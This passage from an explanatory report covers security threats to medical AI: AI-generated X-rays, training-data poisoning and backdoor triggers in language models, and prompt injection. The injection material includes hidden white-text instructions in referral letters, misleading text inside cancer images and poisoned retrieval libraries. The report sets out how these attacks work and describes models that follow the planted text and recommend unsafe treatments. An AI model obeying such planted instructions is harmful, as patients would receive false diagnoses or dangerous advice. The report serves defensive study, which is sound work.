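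An altered scan also weakens the second opinion that hospitals might expect from AI. As with the forged lactate, the doctor and the model rely on the same false data, so the model's agreement with the radiologist isn't independent confirmation.

### Entire X-rays made by AI

In 2019 a forger needed a specially trained network, but by 2025 a general-purpose chatbot could produce a convincing X-ray from a written request. Mickael Tordjman of Mount Sinai in New York and his colleagues tested whether radiologists could recognise such images and published the results in *Radiology* in March 2026. According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the study involved 17 radiologists from six countries and 264 X-rays, half genuine and half synthetic.

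The first 154 images included 77 from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The radiologists assessed the images' quality and gave diagnoses without knowing the study's purpose. Seven of the 17 noticed unprompted that some images were AI-generated, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

Seven of the 17 radiologists, or 41%, noticed AI-generated images when they did not know the study's purpose. This figure doesn't measure how many of the 77 fakes they found, because a reader who became suspicious of one image counted the same as a reader who noticed dozens. AI or Not, a company with its own detection software, wrongly states in a press release that radiologists "correctly identified only 41% of deepfake X-rays". RSNA may have encouraged the mistake by writing that "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images".

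Once the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they distinguished real from fake in the GPT-4o set with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% and were unrelated to years of experience. Average accuracy was 70% on a second set of 110 chest X-rays, which included fakes made by a specialised model, RoentGen. These accuracy figures count both fakes that readers caught and genuine images they correctly called genuine. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, quotes the researchers as saying that one in five fakes escaped detection. If that applies to the GPT-4o set, the readers must also have called about three in ten genuine X-rays fake.

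The most common sign of a fake was bone that looked too smooth. Such signs may disappear as image models improve. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found lower detection rates with two newer models. Four radiologists recognised 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone and 34.0% of those made from text and a real, normal X-ray. The studies used different readers and images, so the newer models may not account for the whole difference.

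Across both methods, Wang and colleagues report that the radiologists caught 45.0% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 7.6% of the genuine X-rays. This rate of false alarms would make visual checks impractical in a hospital, where fakes are presumably rare. In an archive of 100,000 X-rays with ten fakes, radiologists with these error rates would flag four or five of the fakes and about 7,600 genuine images.

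These findings do not directly update the CT-GAN results. A wholly synthetic X-ray can show signs of forgery anywhere, including in the spine, the grain and the symmetry of the lungs. A locally altered scan can show them only in a small region, and the rest matches the patient's earlier images, which an invented chest might not match at all. The tasks also differed, since readers made diagnoses in CT-GAN's first trial but sorted real images from fake ones in Tordjman's later rounds. Wang's second method is somewhat closer to tampering because it starts from a real X-ray, but the model still generates the whole image, and the starting X-ray belongs to someone other than the patient with the disease. Tordjman expects synthetic CT and MRI images to come next, though Mirsky and colleagues had already synthesized small regions inside CT scans in 2019.

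### Encryption and signatures

Radiologists miss too many altered images to serve as the main defence, so hospitals need to protect the files. Encryption in transit scrambles a scan at the sending machine so that only the receiving machine can read it. Modern protocols also detect changes made on the way, and certificates let each machine verify the other's identity. If the hospital had encrypted both of the scanner's connections properly, the researchers' device would have collected unreadable data.

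This protection ends when the scan arrives. The PACS server has to decrypt a scan to process it, so an intruder who controls that server can alter the scan there. The same is true of the radiologist's computer.

When a scan is complete, the scanner calculates a hash of the file and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a digital signature, which stays with the file. The viewing software recalculates the hash and checks it against the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has altered the scan, the check fails. An intruder without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for the altered scan, so the hospital doesn't need to keep a separate copy of each hash out of the intruder's reach.

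A signature would have exposed any change made to the dummy's scan after signing, on the cable or on the PACS server, provided that the viewing software checked the signature. It would not have stopped the researchers from reading the scan. An AI model that takes scans straight from the PACS would need the same check, or it would analyse a forgery that the radiologist's software rejects. An intruder inside the viewing software could still swap the image after the check. Signing also would not reveal earlier changes, so it would not prevent fraud by a clinic that controls its own scanner.

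Mirsky and colleagues consider signatures the best way to detect this attack. They also discuss digital watermarks, hidden patterns that tampering would damage, but these add noise to the image and could interfere with diagnosis. Software can also look for traces of forgery. One such method, designed for photographs, did not work on their altered CT scans without adaptation, because the calculation that builds a CT image changes the noise the method relies on.

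Old equipment makes encryption harder and signing harder still. A PACS that has to accept scans from a machine without encryption must keep an unencrypted connection open. If the viewing software rejects unsigned scans, the hospital can't use its old scanner. If the software accepts them, an intruder can delete the signature from an altered scan and pass it off as one from the old machine. The hospital could require signatures only from its newer scanners, but then the intruder might change the label that identifies the scanner.

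Replacing the equipment takes a long time. Finlayson and colleagues note that most American hospitals in 2013 were still using a set of diagnosis codes from 1978, although its successor came out in 1990. Estimates for the switch reached $20 million for a large health centre and 15 years. Securing a scanner is a different job, but the delay gives an idea of how long a known weakness in hospital software could remain.

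DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already supported digital signatures in 2019, and some PACS suppliers offered the feature, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a PACS that used it. Their evidence on encryption came mainly from one hospital and one supplier, so it doesn't establish how many hospitals encrypt or sign their scans in 2025 and 2026. The 2026 X-ray study doesn't measure this either. RSNA recommends signing images at capture, which suggests that the practice was not yet routine but is weak evidence of how many hospitals lack it. HHS gave similar advice in July 2019 and added that administrators should check whether radiologists' software verifies the signatures.

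## Medical language models trained on poisoned text

A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a scan since it left the scanner, but it doesn't protect against data poisoning, in which someone plants false information in the data used to train the model that reads the scan. Poisoning is a particular concern for large language models because their developers gather much of the training text from the open web, where anyone can publish.

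### False articles in a public training set

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Daniel Alber of New York University and his colleagues tested how little false text it takes to make a language model give harmful medical answers. They simulated an attack on a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site.

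The dataset was the Pile, a large public collection of text. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo model write 150,000 articles full of medical misinformation, according to a New Scientist piece reposted as Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that writing them took 24 hours. The team then replaced genuine text in the dataset with some of these articles and trained models on the result.

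A real attacker would have to publish the articles online and wait for a developer's software to collect them. NYU Langone, the hospital system behind the study, says the team showed how someone could hide a false article in a web page's code, where visitors would not see it but text-collecting software might. One example was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. According to a company blog post about the research, AMPLYFI's *data poisoning the silent threat to medical market intelligence and llms*, 27.4% of the medical concepts in the Pile come from vulnerable parts of the collection, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

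The Pile mentions each of the study's 60 medical topics more than 200,000 times on average, so replacing even half a percent of one topic's mentions means writing more than a thousand false ones. The researchers therefore looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that still had an effect, using vaccines as their subject. An Ars Technica article, reposted as Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, reports that they never reached a harmless amount. When misinformation made up 0.01% of the training data, over 10% of the answers contained wrong information. At 0.001%, over 7% of the answers were still harmful, so a tenfold cut in false text reduced the bad answers by only about a third. The poisoned models also did worse on medical topics that the false articles had not targeted.

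The study's smallest attack replaced 0.001% of the training text, or one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with vaccine misinformation. This "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", according to a sentence from the study that Futurism quotes. The figure shouldn't be compared directly with the 7%, which is a share of all answers rather than an increase. The wording also doesn't specify whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If an unpoisoned model gave harmful answers 10% of the time, a relative increase of 4.8% would bring that to about 10.5%, and an increase of 4.8 percentage points would bring it to 14.8%.

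The million tokens amounted to 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate. The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the largest version of Meta's LLaMA 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than US$100. NYU Langone writes that the team injected misinformation into popular models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2", but this must be a mistake, at least for LLaMA 2, because the researchers would not have needed to estimate what an attack on that model would require if they had carried one out. Carew, in a digest for physicians, points out that the study also used only one training dataset.

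### Why the usual tests found nothing

Developers compare medical language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on the most popular open-source benchmarks, so the scores did not reveal the poisoning.

Benchmarks can miss poisoning that affects only one topic. Suppose a clean model gets 800 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions right, and none of the questions are about vaccines. A model poisoned only with false claims about vaccines would also get 800 right. If five of the questions were about vaccines instead, and the poisoned model got one more of them wrong than the clean model did, it would score 79.9% rather than 80%. Nobody would notice that drop, because using a different 1,000 questions of equal difficulty would typically change the score by more than a percentage point. Multiple-choice exams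 can also miss the fault, because a model may choose the right option and still write something false when a patient asks an open question.

Direct questions would work better. If 7% of a model's answers about vaccines are harmful, 42 independent questions on the topic have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. But the tester has to think to ask about vaccines. Covering 60 topics this way takes about 2,500 questions, and someone with medical knowledge has to judge the answers. Clean models also make mistakes, so a few bad answers don't show that a model was poisoned until the tester has compared them with answers to the same questions from a model known to be clean.

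Benchmarks can also miss tampering when someone edits a finished model instead of its training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, and its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a paper on how hospitals should supervise these models, concludes that a good benchmark score cannot be the main evidence of safety.

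### A share of the data or a fixed number?

The estimate of 40,000 articles for LLaMA 2 assumes that an attacker needs to poison the same share of the training data however large the dataset is. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports a case where this is wrong. The researchers trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text, as developers normally do.

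The researchers used poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the rise at the end of training exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

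The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Alber's team replaced a million tokens with 2,000 articles in its smallest attack, so the two studies differed less in the amount of poisoned text than in the number of documents.

Souly and colleagues also taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German at a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. The same was true when they further trained a chat model to answer harmful requests if the trigger was present, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) tested 23 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly.

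Such a backdoor may not survive in a finished product. Before release, developers train a model further to make it helpful and to stop it answering dangerous requests. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues report that backdoors planted during initial training did not survive this later training, though they tested this only on smaller models. More training on clean text also weakened the German backdoor. They cite earlier work in which backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models, but those researchers had added the backdoors after initial training. Souly and colleagues therefore do not claim to have demonstrated a complete attack.

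The two studies don't contradict each other, because one tested a backdoor and the other tested general misinformation. A backdoor's rare trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean text, so adding more clean text gives the model no examples of the phrase followed by normal writing. Vaccines appear in the clean text hundreds of thousands of times, mostly with correct information, and each of those passages counteracts the misinformation. It therefore makes sense that a backdoor needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, however much clean text there is, but it's doubtful that the same holds for general misinformation. If it did, which neither study tested, 2,000 articles would be enough for LLaMA 2 as well, instead of 40,000.

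### From gibberish to missed tumours

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, January 2026) reviews 41 security studies. It concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise clinical AI whatever the size of its training set, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. In one hypothetical case, an insider adds 250 images to a training set of a million, or 0.025%, and the model then misses early lung cancer in certain groups of patients.

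The review's evidence for medical imaging is weaker than its claim suggests. To support the claim that 200 to 400 poisoned images are enough in a dataset of either 10,000 or a million, it cites a paper on BadNets, which are neural networks with a planted backdoor. An earlier version of that paper, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), describes classifiers for handwritten digits and American street signs. The attacker carries out the entire training for a customer, and so has far more control than a radiology technician who can only contribute images. For the general claim that a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough, the review cites Souly's work on language models and *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020). But the latter warns that poisoning results are highly sensitive to the test set-up and may not carry over to realistic settings,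 which is a reason for caution about the review's claim.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) provides better support. It tested an attack on a model that learns to match images to text, using a training set of three million examples. With the same number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about as often on smaller sets, except when only 75 examples among more than a million were poisoned. This suggests that a fixed number can also work for images, as long as it isn't too small. Some medical imaging models learn by the same method, though the experiment did not include one.

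*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) also provides direct evidence that someone can plant a backdoor in a model that reads chest X-rays. Researchers poisoned 1% of a small set of pneumonia images, and the trigger then produced the wrong answer 98.9% of the time. But 1% of a million images would be 10,000, which is 40 times the 250 in Abtahi's example. The experiment varied the share of poisoned images but not the size of the dataset, so it doesn't show whether 250 would be enough.

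The same researchers tested software that looks for poisoned images by the unusual patterns they cause inside a model. On the pneumonia images, the software rated a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one at least 99.6% of the time. At that rate, in a set of a million images, an average of up to 4,000 clean images would still be ahead of any given poisoned one in the queue for inspection. They also report a configuration in which the attack succeeded and the software had a blind spot.

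A further difficulty with Abtahi's lung cancer example is that the trigger is a characteristic of the patient. This makes the attack simpler in one way, because nobody has to add a mark to the scan when the model is in use. The review cites research in which AI recognised patients' race from medical images, so a model could perhaps pick up such a characteristic. But unlike a rare phrase, the characteristic also appears in the clean data. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 correctly labelled early cancers from the targeted group, and the insider adds 250 more labelled "healthy". One in five of the group's cancers now has a false label, which might make the model noticeably worse. If the clean dataset grows tenfold, the same 250 images are only one in 41 of the group's cancers and their effect probably shrinks, so the share of poisoned images does seem to matter in this kind of attack.

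*Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* is the closest evidence for triage. It describes an experiment on a model that predicts from health records whether a patient will die. The trigger was a pattern of missing values, such as tests nobody had ordered, which would attract little attention because gaps in records are so common. The researchers could also aim the attack at a chosen group of patients. Their results support the possibility of a backdoor in triage software, but not the figure of 100 to 500, because they measured the poison as a percentage of the training data.

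### Eight scenarios and an estimated delay

Abtahi and colleagues also describe eight hypothetical attacks on hospitals. Besides a pneumonia model that fails for certain patients, these include a language model that learns from biased feedback to favour particular drugs, and software that learns to give some surgeons better operating times. In another, one hospital poisons a cancer model that many hospitals train together. The others involve fake patients who give false histories to AI note-taking software, altered records of past organ transplants, crisis triage, and a supplier whose poisoned model reaches dozens or hundreds of hospitals. The authors rate their confidence as medium for five of the scenarios and low for the other three.

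Their estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months is a judgment, since they had no real cases to measure. The review's estimates range from 3 to 6 months for the scheduling software to more than a year for the supplier and 3 to 5 years for organ transplants, where operations are few and outcomes take years to appear. A long delay is believable, because the QRISK2 calculator's faults went unnoticed for about seven years, but that was an accident in one product and can't confirm an estimate for deliberate poisoning.

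The review argues that privacy law would slow the search. In the scenario with the fake patients, each visit looks genuine on its own, and only a comparison of many patients' records would reveal that dozens of strangers had told the same story. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and GDPR, the European data protection regulation, restrict such comparisons, and according to the review most hospitals avoid them for fear of breaking the rules. A similar problem arises in federated learning, where hospitals train a shared model by exchanging updates to its weights but keep their patients' data to themselves. If one hospital's update is poisoned, the others can't look at the data behind it.

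The paper acknowledges that both laws allow hospitals to process data for their own operations and for legitimate security purposes, and it describes the difficulties as operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers. It does not measure how much time the rules would add. Much of the search also does not require comparing patients. A hospital can question a model about vaccines, or have a radiologist recheck the labels on its own training images, without combining anyone's records.

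### Tracing data to its source

The earliest defence is to record where every training document or image came from, who supplied it and when. Developers can then leave out sources they don't trust. If they later discover that a source was poisoned, they can find and remove everything that came from it, then retrain the model. Without such records, they may have to discard the whole dataset or keep a model they can no longer trust. Abtahi and colleagues say that hospital image archives often lack these records.

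Records of origin also make it easier to check samples. In one of the review's examples, 50 hospitals contribute 20,000 images each, and one hospital's contribution includes 250 poisoned images. The review calls these entirely invisible to statistical anomaly detection, but their visibility depends on whether the images are pooled or checked by hospital. One in 4,000 of the pooled images is poisoned, so a random check of 300 has a 7% chance of including at least one. Within that hospital's own contribution, the proportion is one in 80, and the same check has a 98% chance. Covering all 50 hospitals this way would require radiologists to examine 15,000 images and recognise a poisoned one when they saw it. They might miss a faint trigger pattern, though a false label on an obvious tumour would stand out.

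A trusted source can also contain false material. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of one common training dataset. That is 270 times the smallest share that had an effect in Alber's study. An insider's images would also carry the hospital's genuine name. None of these studies measured how well source tracing would catch poisoned data in practice. Source tracing also covers only training data, and *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes instructions hidden in documents that a model retrieves during use as often the more pressing risk.

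### Checking answers against known facts

Alber's team proposed checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them. This check can be applied regardless of what went wrong in training. One entry in the graph might link metformin to type 2 diabetes with the relationship "treats". Software breaks an answer into claims of this form and looks each one up. If the model writes that metformin treats measles, the software finds no such link and flags the answer. The same lookup always gives the same result, and a clinician can see which claim failed.

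In a simulation, the method caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, almost in real time and on ordinary computers, according to NYU Langone. That figure is the method's sensitivity, which doesn't measure how many good answers it flagged by mistake. AMPLYFI also gives an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines sensitivity (R) with precision (P), the share of flagged items that are harmful, in the formula F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Solving for P gives about 80%, so roughly one in five flags was a false alarm.

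Because harmful answers are rare in a hospital, false alarms would probably be a bigger problem there than in the test, as with fake X-rays. If half of the test passages were harmful, an assumption made only for illustration, these figures mean that the software wrongly flagged about 23% of the good ones. If 70 of 1,000 answers were harmful, it would then catch 64 of them and wrongly flag about 210 good ones. Clinicians who already ignore many alerts might soon ignore these too.

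A knowledge graph may also lack a new treatment, in which case the software would flag a correct answer about it. The software would struggle with an answer that is dangerous because it omits something, such as a warning about pregnancy, since there is no false claim to look up. The evidence for this check comes from one simulation by the team that developed it. Even so, the check may be more useful than trying to repair the model. AMPLYFI reports that better prompts, retrieved reference documents and further training were not enough to stop the misinformation from poisoned models.

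### Comparing different models

Abtahi and colleagues propose a system called MEDLEY, which runs several models on the same case and looks for disagreements. The models could come from different suppliers or be successive versions of one product. If poisoning affects only one model, its answers should differ from the others' on the targeted cases. Two of the researchers had described MEDLEY in an earlier paper.

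Disagreement alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because the review reports that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. Suppose two models normally disagree on 4% of 10,000 scans, or about 400, and a backdoor adds ten more. Chance would often change the total by 20. But if all ten are among 100 scans from one group of patients, disagreements in that group rise from about 4 to 14, which deserves investigation. MEDLEY is therefore meant to look for clusters of disagreement, by patient group or over time. Someone still has to work out whether the cause is poisoning, a change in the patients or an improvement in one of the models.

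The method also depends on the models having different weaknesses. Models from two suppliers could give the same wrong answer if they were trained on the same poisoned web text or built on the same poisoned base model, and their agreement would look like confirmation. The MEDLEY paper labels every configuration as unvalidated and does not assess what the method would cost to run or how many alerts it would produce.

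## Hidden instructions in the records and images a model reads

In prompt injection, an attacker puts text or image content in something a language model will read, such as a referral letter, a scan or a web page, and the model treats that content as an instruction rather than as data. Unlike data poisoning, this works on a finished model without altering it.

### Why a model may follow a letter

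Ordinary hospital software keeps instructions separate from data. A record system, for example, stores a referral letter in a text field and displays it without acting on anything written there. A language model has no separate field for data. Before each answer, the software around the model joins the supplier's standing instructions, the doctor's question and any documents it has fetched into one long text, and the model computes its answer from all of it. Labels can mark where the letter starts and ends, but they are part of the same text. Developers train these models to carry out requests, and nothing in the computation guarantees that a request in the letter will have less influence on the answer than the doctor's question.

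In a hypothetical case, a letter about a man with chest pain contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI system to call the case routine. The doctor reading the letter can't see it. Software that extracts text usually ignores its colour, so the model receives the instruction with the rest of the letter and may summarise the case as routine.

The hospital's usual checks would then find nothing wrong. The hash of the model's weights would still match, and the audit log would correctly show that a letter arrived and a doctor asked for a summary. An investigator who still has the letter's file could find the hidden line by extracting all its text. If the attacker instead added words to the doctor's question on its way to an outside AI provider, the patient's record would not contain them, and only a stored copy of exactly what the model received would show the change.

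### Words inside cancer images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this attack on models that read both images and text. They collected 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. They asked four general-purpose models to describe each image, then repeated the request with added text telling the model to report a healthy organ. They placed this text in the written request, in the image itself or in another image shown just before it.

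Across 594 attacks, the share of cancers that GPT-4o missed rose from 22% to 89%. The share rose from 41% to 92% for Reka Core, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This attack needed only a sentence and no access to the model's files, whereas older kinds of adversarial image require a calculation for every pixel. Tiny or very faint writing worked about as well as large, clear writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint writing was much less effective on the two Claude models. Text in the preceding image did less harm overall, though it shows that one bad image can affect how a model reads the next.

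The 594 attacks are variations on 18 images, so they give little evidence of how the rates would differ across patients. Every image showed cancer, so the study also could not test whether hidden text would make a model report disease in a healthy person.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, gave four models 100 surgical video clips and asked questions such as whether there was bleeding or a needle in view. Misleading text in the request cut the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 45%. A false caption shown throughout the clip lowered it to 50%, while one shown briefly lowered it to just over 70%. On ten clips without bleeding, a caption announcing a bleed reduced the accuracy of another model, Qwen 2.5-VL, from 70% to 3%.

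Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers sometimes included an unprompted warning that a caption didn't fit the video. Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering did not reliably help. On clips with real bleeding and a caption denying it, doing so raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 50% to 37%.

### A chatbot that recommended thalidomide

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), from Asan Medical Center and other Korean institutions, tested the advice that three small commercial models gave to simulated patients. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one three times on each model, both with and without an attack, for a total of 216 dialogues. In the attacks, software added hidden text to the patient's third message. In some scenarios, the text used details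 of the patient's case to make an unsuitable product, such as red ginseng, look appropriate. In the most dangerous scenarios, it cited invented studies or guidelines.

The models recommended an unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 controls. All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused every time to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The simulated patients then asked whether the treatment was safe. The unsafe recommendation still stood two turns after it was first made in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues. The paper's breakdown of results by severity doesn't match its list of scenarios. The five "extremely high" harm scenarios should give 45 attacked dialogues, but the paper reports 36.

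A second test produced the much-quoted success rates of 100% on GPT-5, 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team ran a single scenario, thalidomide for a pregnant woman, five times on each model. Even if the runs were independent, five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test is good evidence that flagship models of autumn 2025 could fail in this way, but very weak evidence of how often. The team had also refined the attack since the first test, so the results don't show whether large models are safer than small ones.

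Newer models have since replaced all three. Zhang's surgical study came out in July 2026 but used models from 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't settle how their successors would perform.

In both of Lee's tests, the hidden text went into the patient's own message, much as it would in an attack through a malicious browser extension. A model may respond differently to hidden text in a doctored referral letter.

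### False statements that give no order

A command to an AI system is out of place in a patient's record, so a filter can look for it. A false statement, such as a wrong dose in a discharge note, is harder to find because it reads like the sentences around it. A false statement isn't prompt injection in the strict sense because it contains no instruction to the model, though some researchers use the term for both. Someone may also have entered the false statement by honest mistake.

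In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar, Eyal Klang and colleagues ran more than 3.4 million prompts on 20 models to measure how often they accept such statements. According to HealthManagement.org's *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, physicians inserted one false recommendation, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, into each of a set of real discharge notes. The team also used 140 health myths from online forums and a set of invented cases.

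Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that, with neutral wording, the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of prompts with discharge notes but only about 8.9% of those with Reddit posts. The rate for the invented cases was also low. The prompts asked the models to look for false information, so a hospital assistant asked only to summarise a note might repeat even more false information.

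Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) quotes Klang's explanation that AI systems "can treat confident medical language as true by default". The comparison between notes and posts doesn't prove this, because they also contained different claims. Recommending cold milk for a sore oesophagus is less obviously wrong than some of the forum myths, which included putting garlic in the rectum. Prompts that changed only the framing provide better evidence. Models accepted a claim more often when the prompt added that a senior clinician had confirmed it, whereas adding that many people believed it lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points.

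GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims across all the texts, and some small models accepted more than 60%. Training on medical text did not reliably help. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, compared commands with false statements by adding one passage to the end of each of 591 cases from US medical licensing exams. Each passage argued for a wrong answer chosen at random. Two of the eight kinds of passage were commands, and the other six were attempts at persuasion. In one case, about a newborn exposed to HIV, the correct answer was the preventive drug zidovudine. A note claiming that experts had agreed on reassurance instead changed the model's answer.

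That case ran on MDAgents, a research system in which several copies of a language model discuss difficult cases as a clinical team would. Existing defences could stop both kinds of command, but the expert-consensus note still had a success rate of 31% against the best defence when the system ran on the model Qwen3.8-27B, and 44% on Llama-3.3-70B.

Using several agents did not reliably help either. With no defence, the eight attacks changed 52% of correct answers to the attacker's choice when Llama worked alone and 61% when it ran as a team. A team can outvote one member's mistake, but every member had read the same false note.

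### Poisoned reference documents

Many medical AI assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a library of guidelines, articles or earlier cases and add the best matches to the model's input. One false document in the library can affect every patient for whom the system retrieves it. Unlike poisoned training data, the document stops affecting new answers once staff find and delete it.

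Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added altered entries, less than 1% of the total, to libraries of medical images and reports. They tested five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Models tend to reject or correct glaring errors that conflict with their training. They were more likely to accept plausible errors, such as a finding described as somewhat less severe than it was.

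On true-or-false questions about one set of chest X-rays, GPT-4o was right 67% of the time without a library, about 90% with a clean one and 78% with a poisoned one. A hospital that added the poisoned library and compared the results only with those from before would therefore have seen an improvement. On a second set of X-rays, the poisoning lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied libraries that accept user contributions, where an attacker could submit false entries without breaking in. Their strongest attack lowered the F1 score of LLaVA-Med, a small medical model, from 58.0 to 47.1. The abstract gives the lowest score as 51.4, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

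*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark from Seoul, measured harm instead of accuracy. It tested 13 open models with instructions hidden in either the user's question or a retrieved document. The share of answers that could cause severe harm ranged from 64% to 99% with the instruction in the question, and from 2% to 64% with it in a document. Instructions in documents more often led to moderately harmful answers.

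This seems to support the idea that models give less weight to a document than to the user, but the two sets also contained different medical questions. The percentages imply only 67 test cases of the first kind and 64 of the second. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers could not read its verdict in about 27% of cases. They counted those cases as "unsafe", so some of the high figures are probably too high.

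The benchmark also assumed that the search had already found the poisoned document. If the search returns a false guideline for one in 50 questions on its topic, and the model then gives a severely harmful answer 20% of the time, 0.4% of questions on that topic (0.02 × 0.2) would get such an answer. A hospital that asks 10,000 such questions a year would still get 40 severely harmful answers.

### Who could put the text there

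Many people outside a hospital can add to what its AI system reads. Clusmann and colleagues point out that patients often have scans made elsewhere, which arrive on an unprotected disc or through a server. Doctors copy text from older notes and other systems into new notes. Patients fill in forms and bring documents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that an attacker only has to place content somewhere a system will look, and doesn't need access to its conversation with the user. The CT-GAN team had to enter the scanner room and connect a device, but an attacker using hidden instructions might need only a letter.

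An attacker would still have to guess whether the hospital uses a language model, what the model reads and what staff ask it. Hidden text may also disappear if someone prints and scans the letter. None of the experiments measured these steps, because the researchers gave the text directly to the models. Sakib and colleagues state that they do not study how the text would enter a record. The success rates therefore apply to text that has already reached the model, and they don't show how likely an attack on a hospital is.

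These experiments also give little evidence of which products on sale would filter out such text. Gemini 1.5 refused the radiology images in Clusmann's study but accepted every surgical video in Zhang's. Qwen 2.5-VL withheld 7% of its answers about the videos. The kind of image, not the hidden instruction, triggered these filters. A supplier may add its own filter around a model, so a hospital would need to test the finished product with harmless hidden text.

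Hidden instructions are more dangerous when the model can place orders than when it only advises a clinician. An agent, which is a model that can operate tools, might cancel a test or order a drug before anyone reads its reasoning. It might also write a false diagnosis into the record, where the next doctor or model would find it entered under a legitimate account.

Evidence on agents comes mostly from outside medicine. The survey reports benchmarks in which hidden instructions succeeded more than 60% of the time against leading models with several tools, and a study of programming assistants in which they succeeded 50% to 80% of the time. A hospital's ordering system may have stricter controls than these test environments, so the figures justify testing clinical agents but shouldn't be read as estimates of their performance.

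### Limits on what the model may do

Restricting a model's permissions limits the damage from a successful attack, however the hidden instructions are worded. A model that summarises records needs to read them but not change them. An ordering assistant can draft orders that take effect only when a doctor signs them, and the software can limit the assistant's access to one patient's record at a time.

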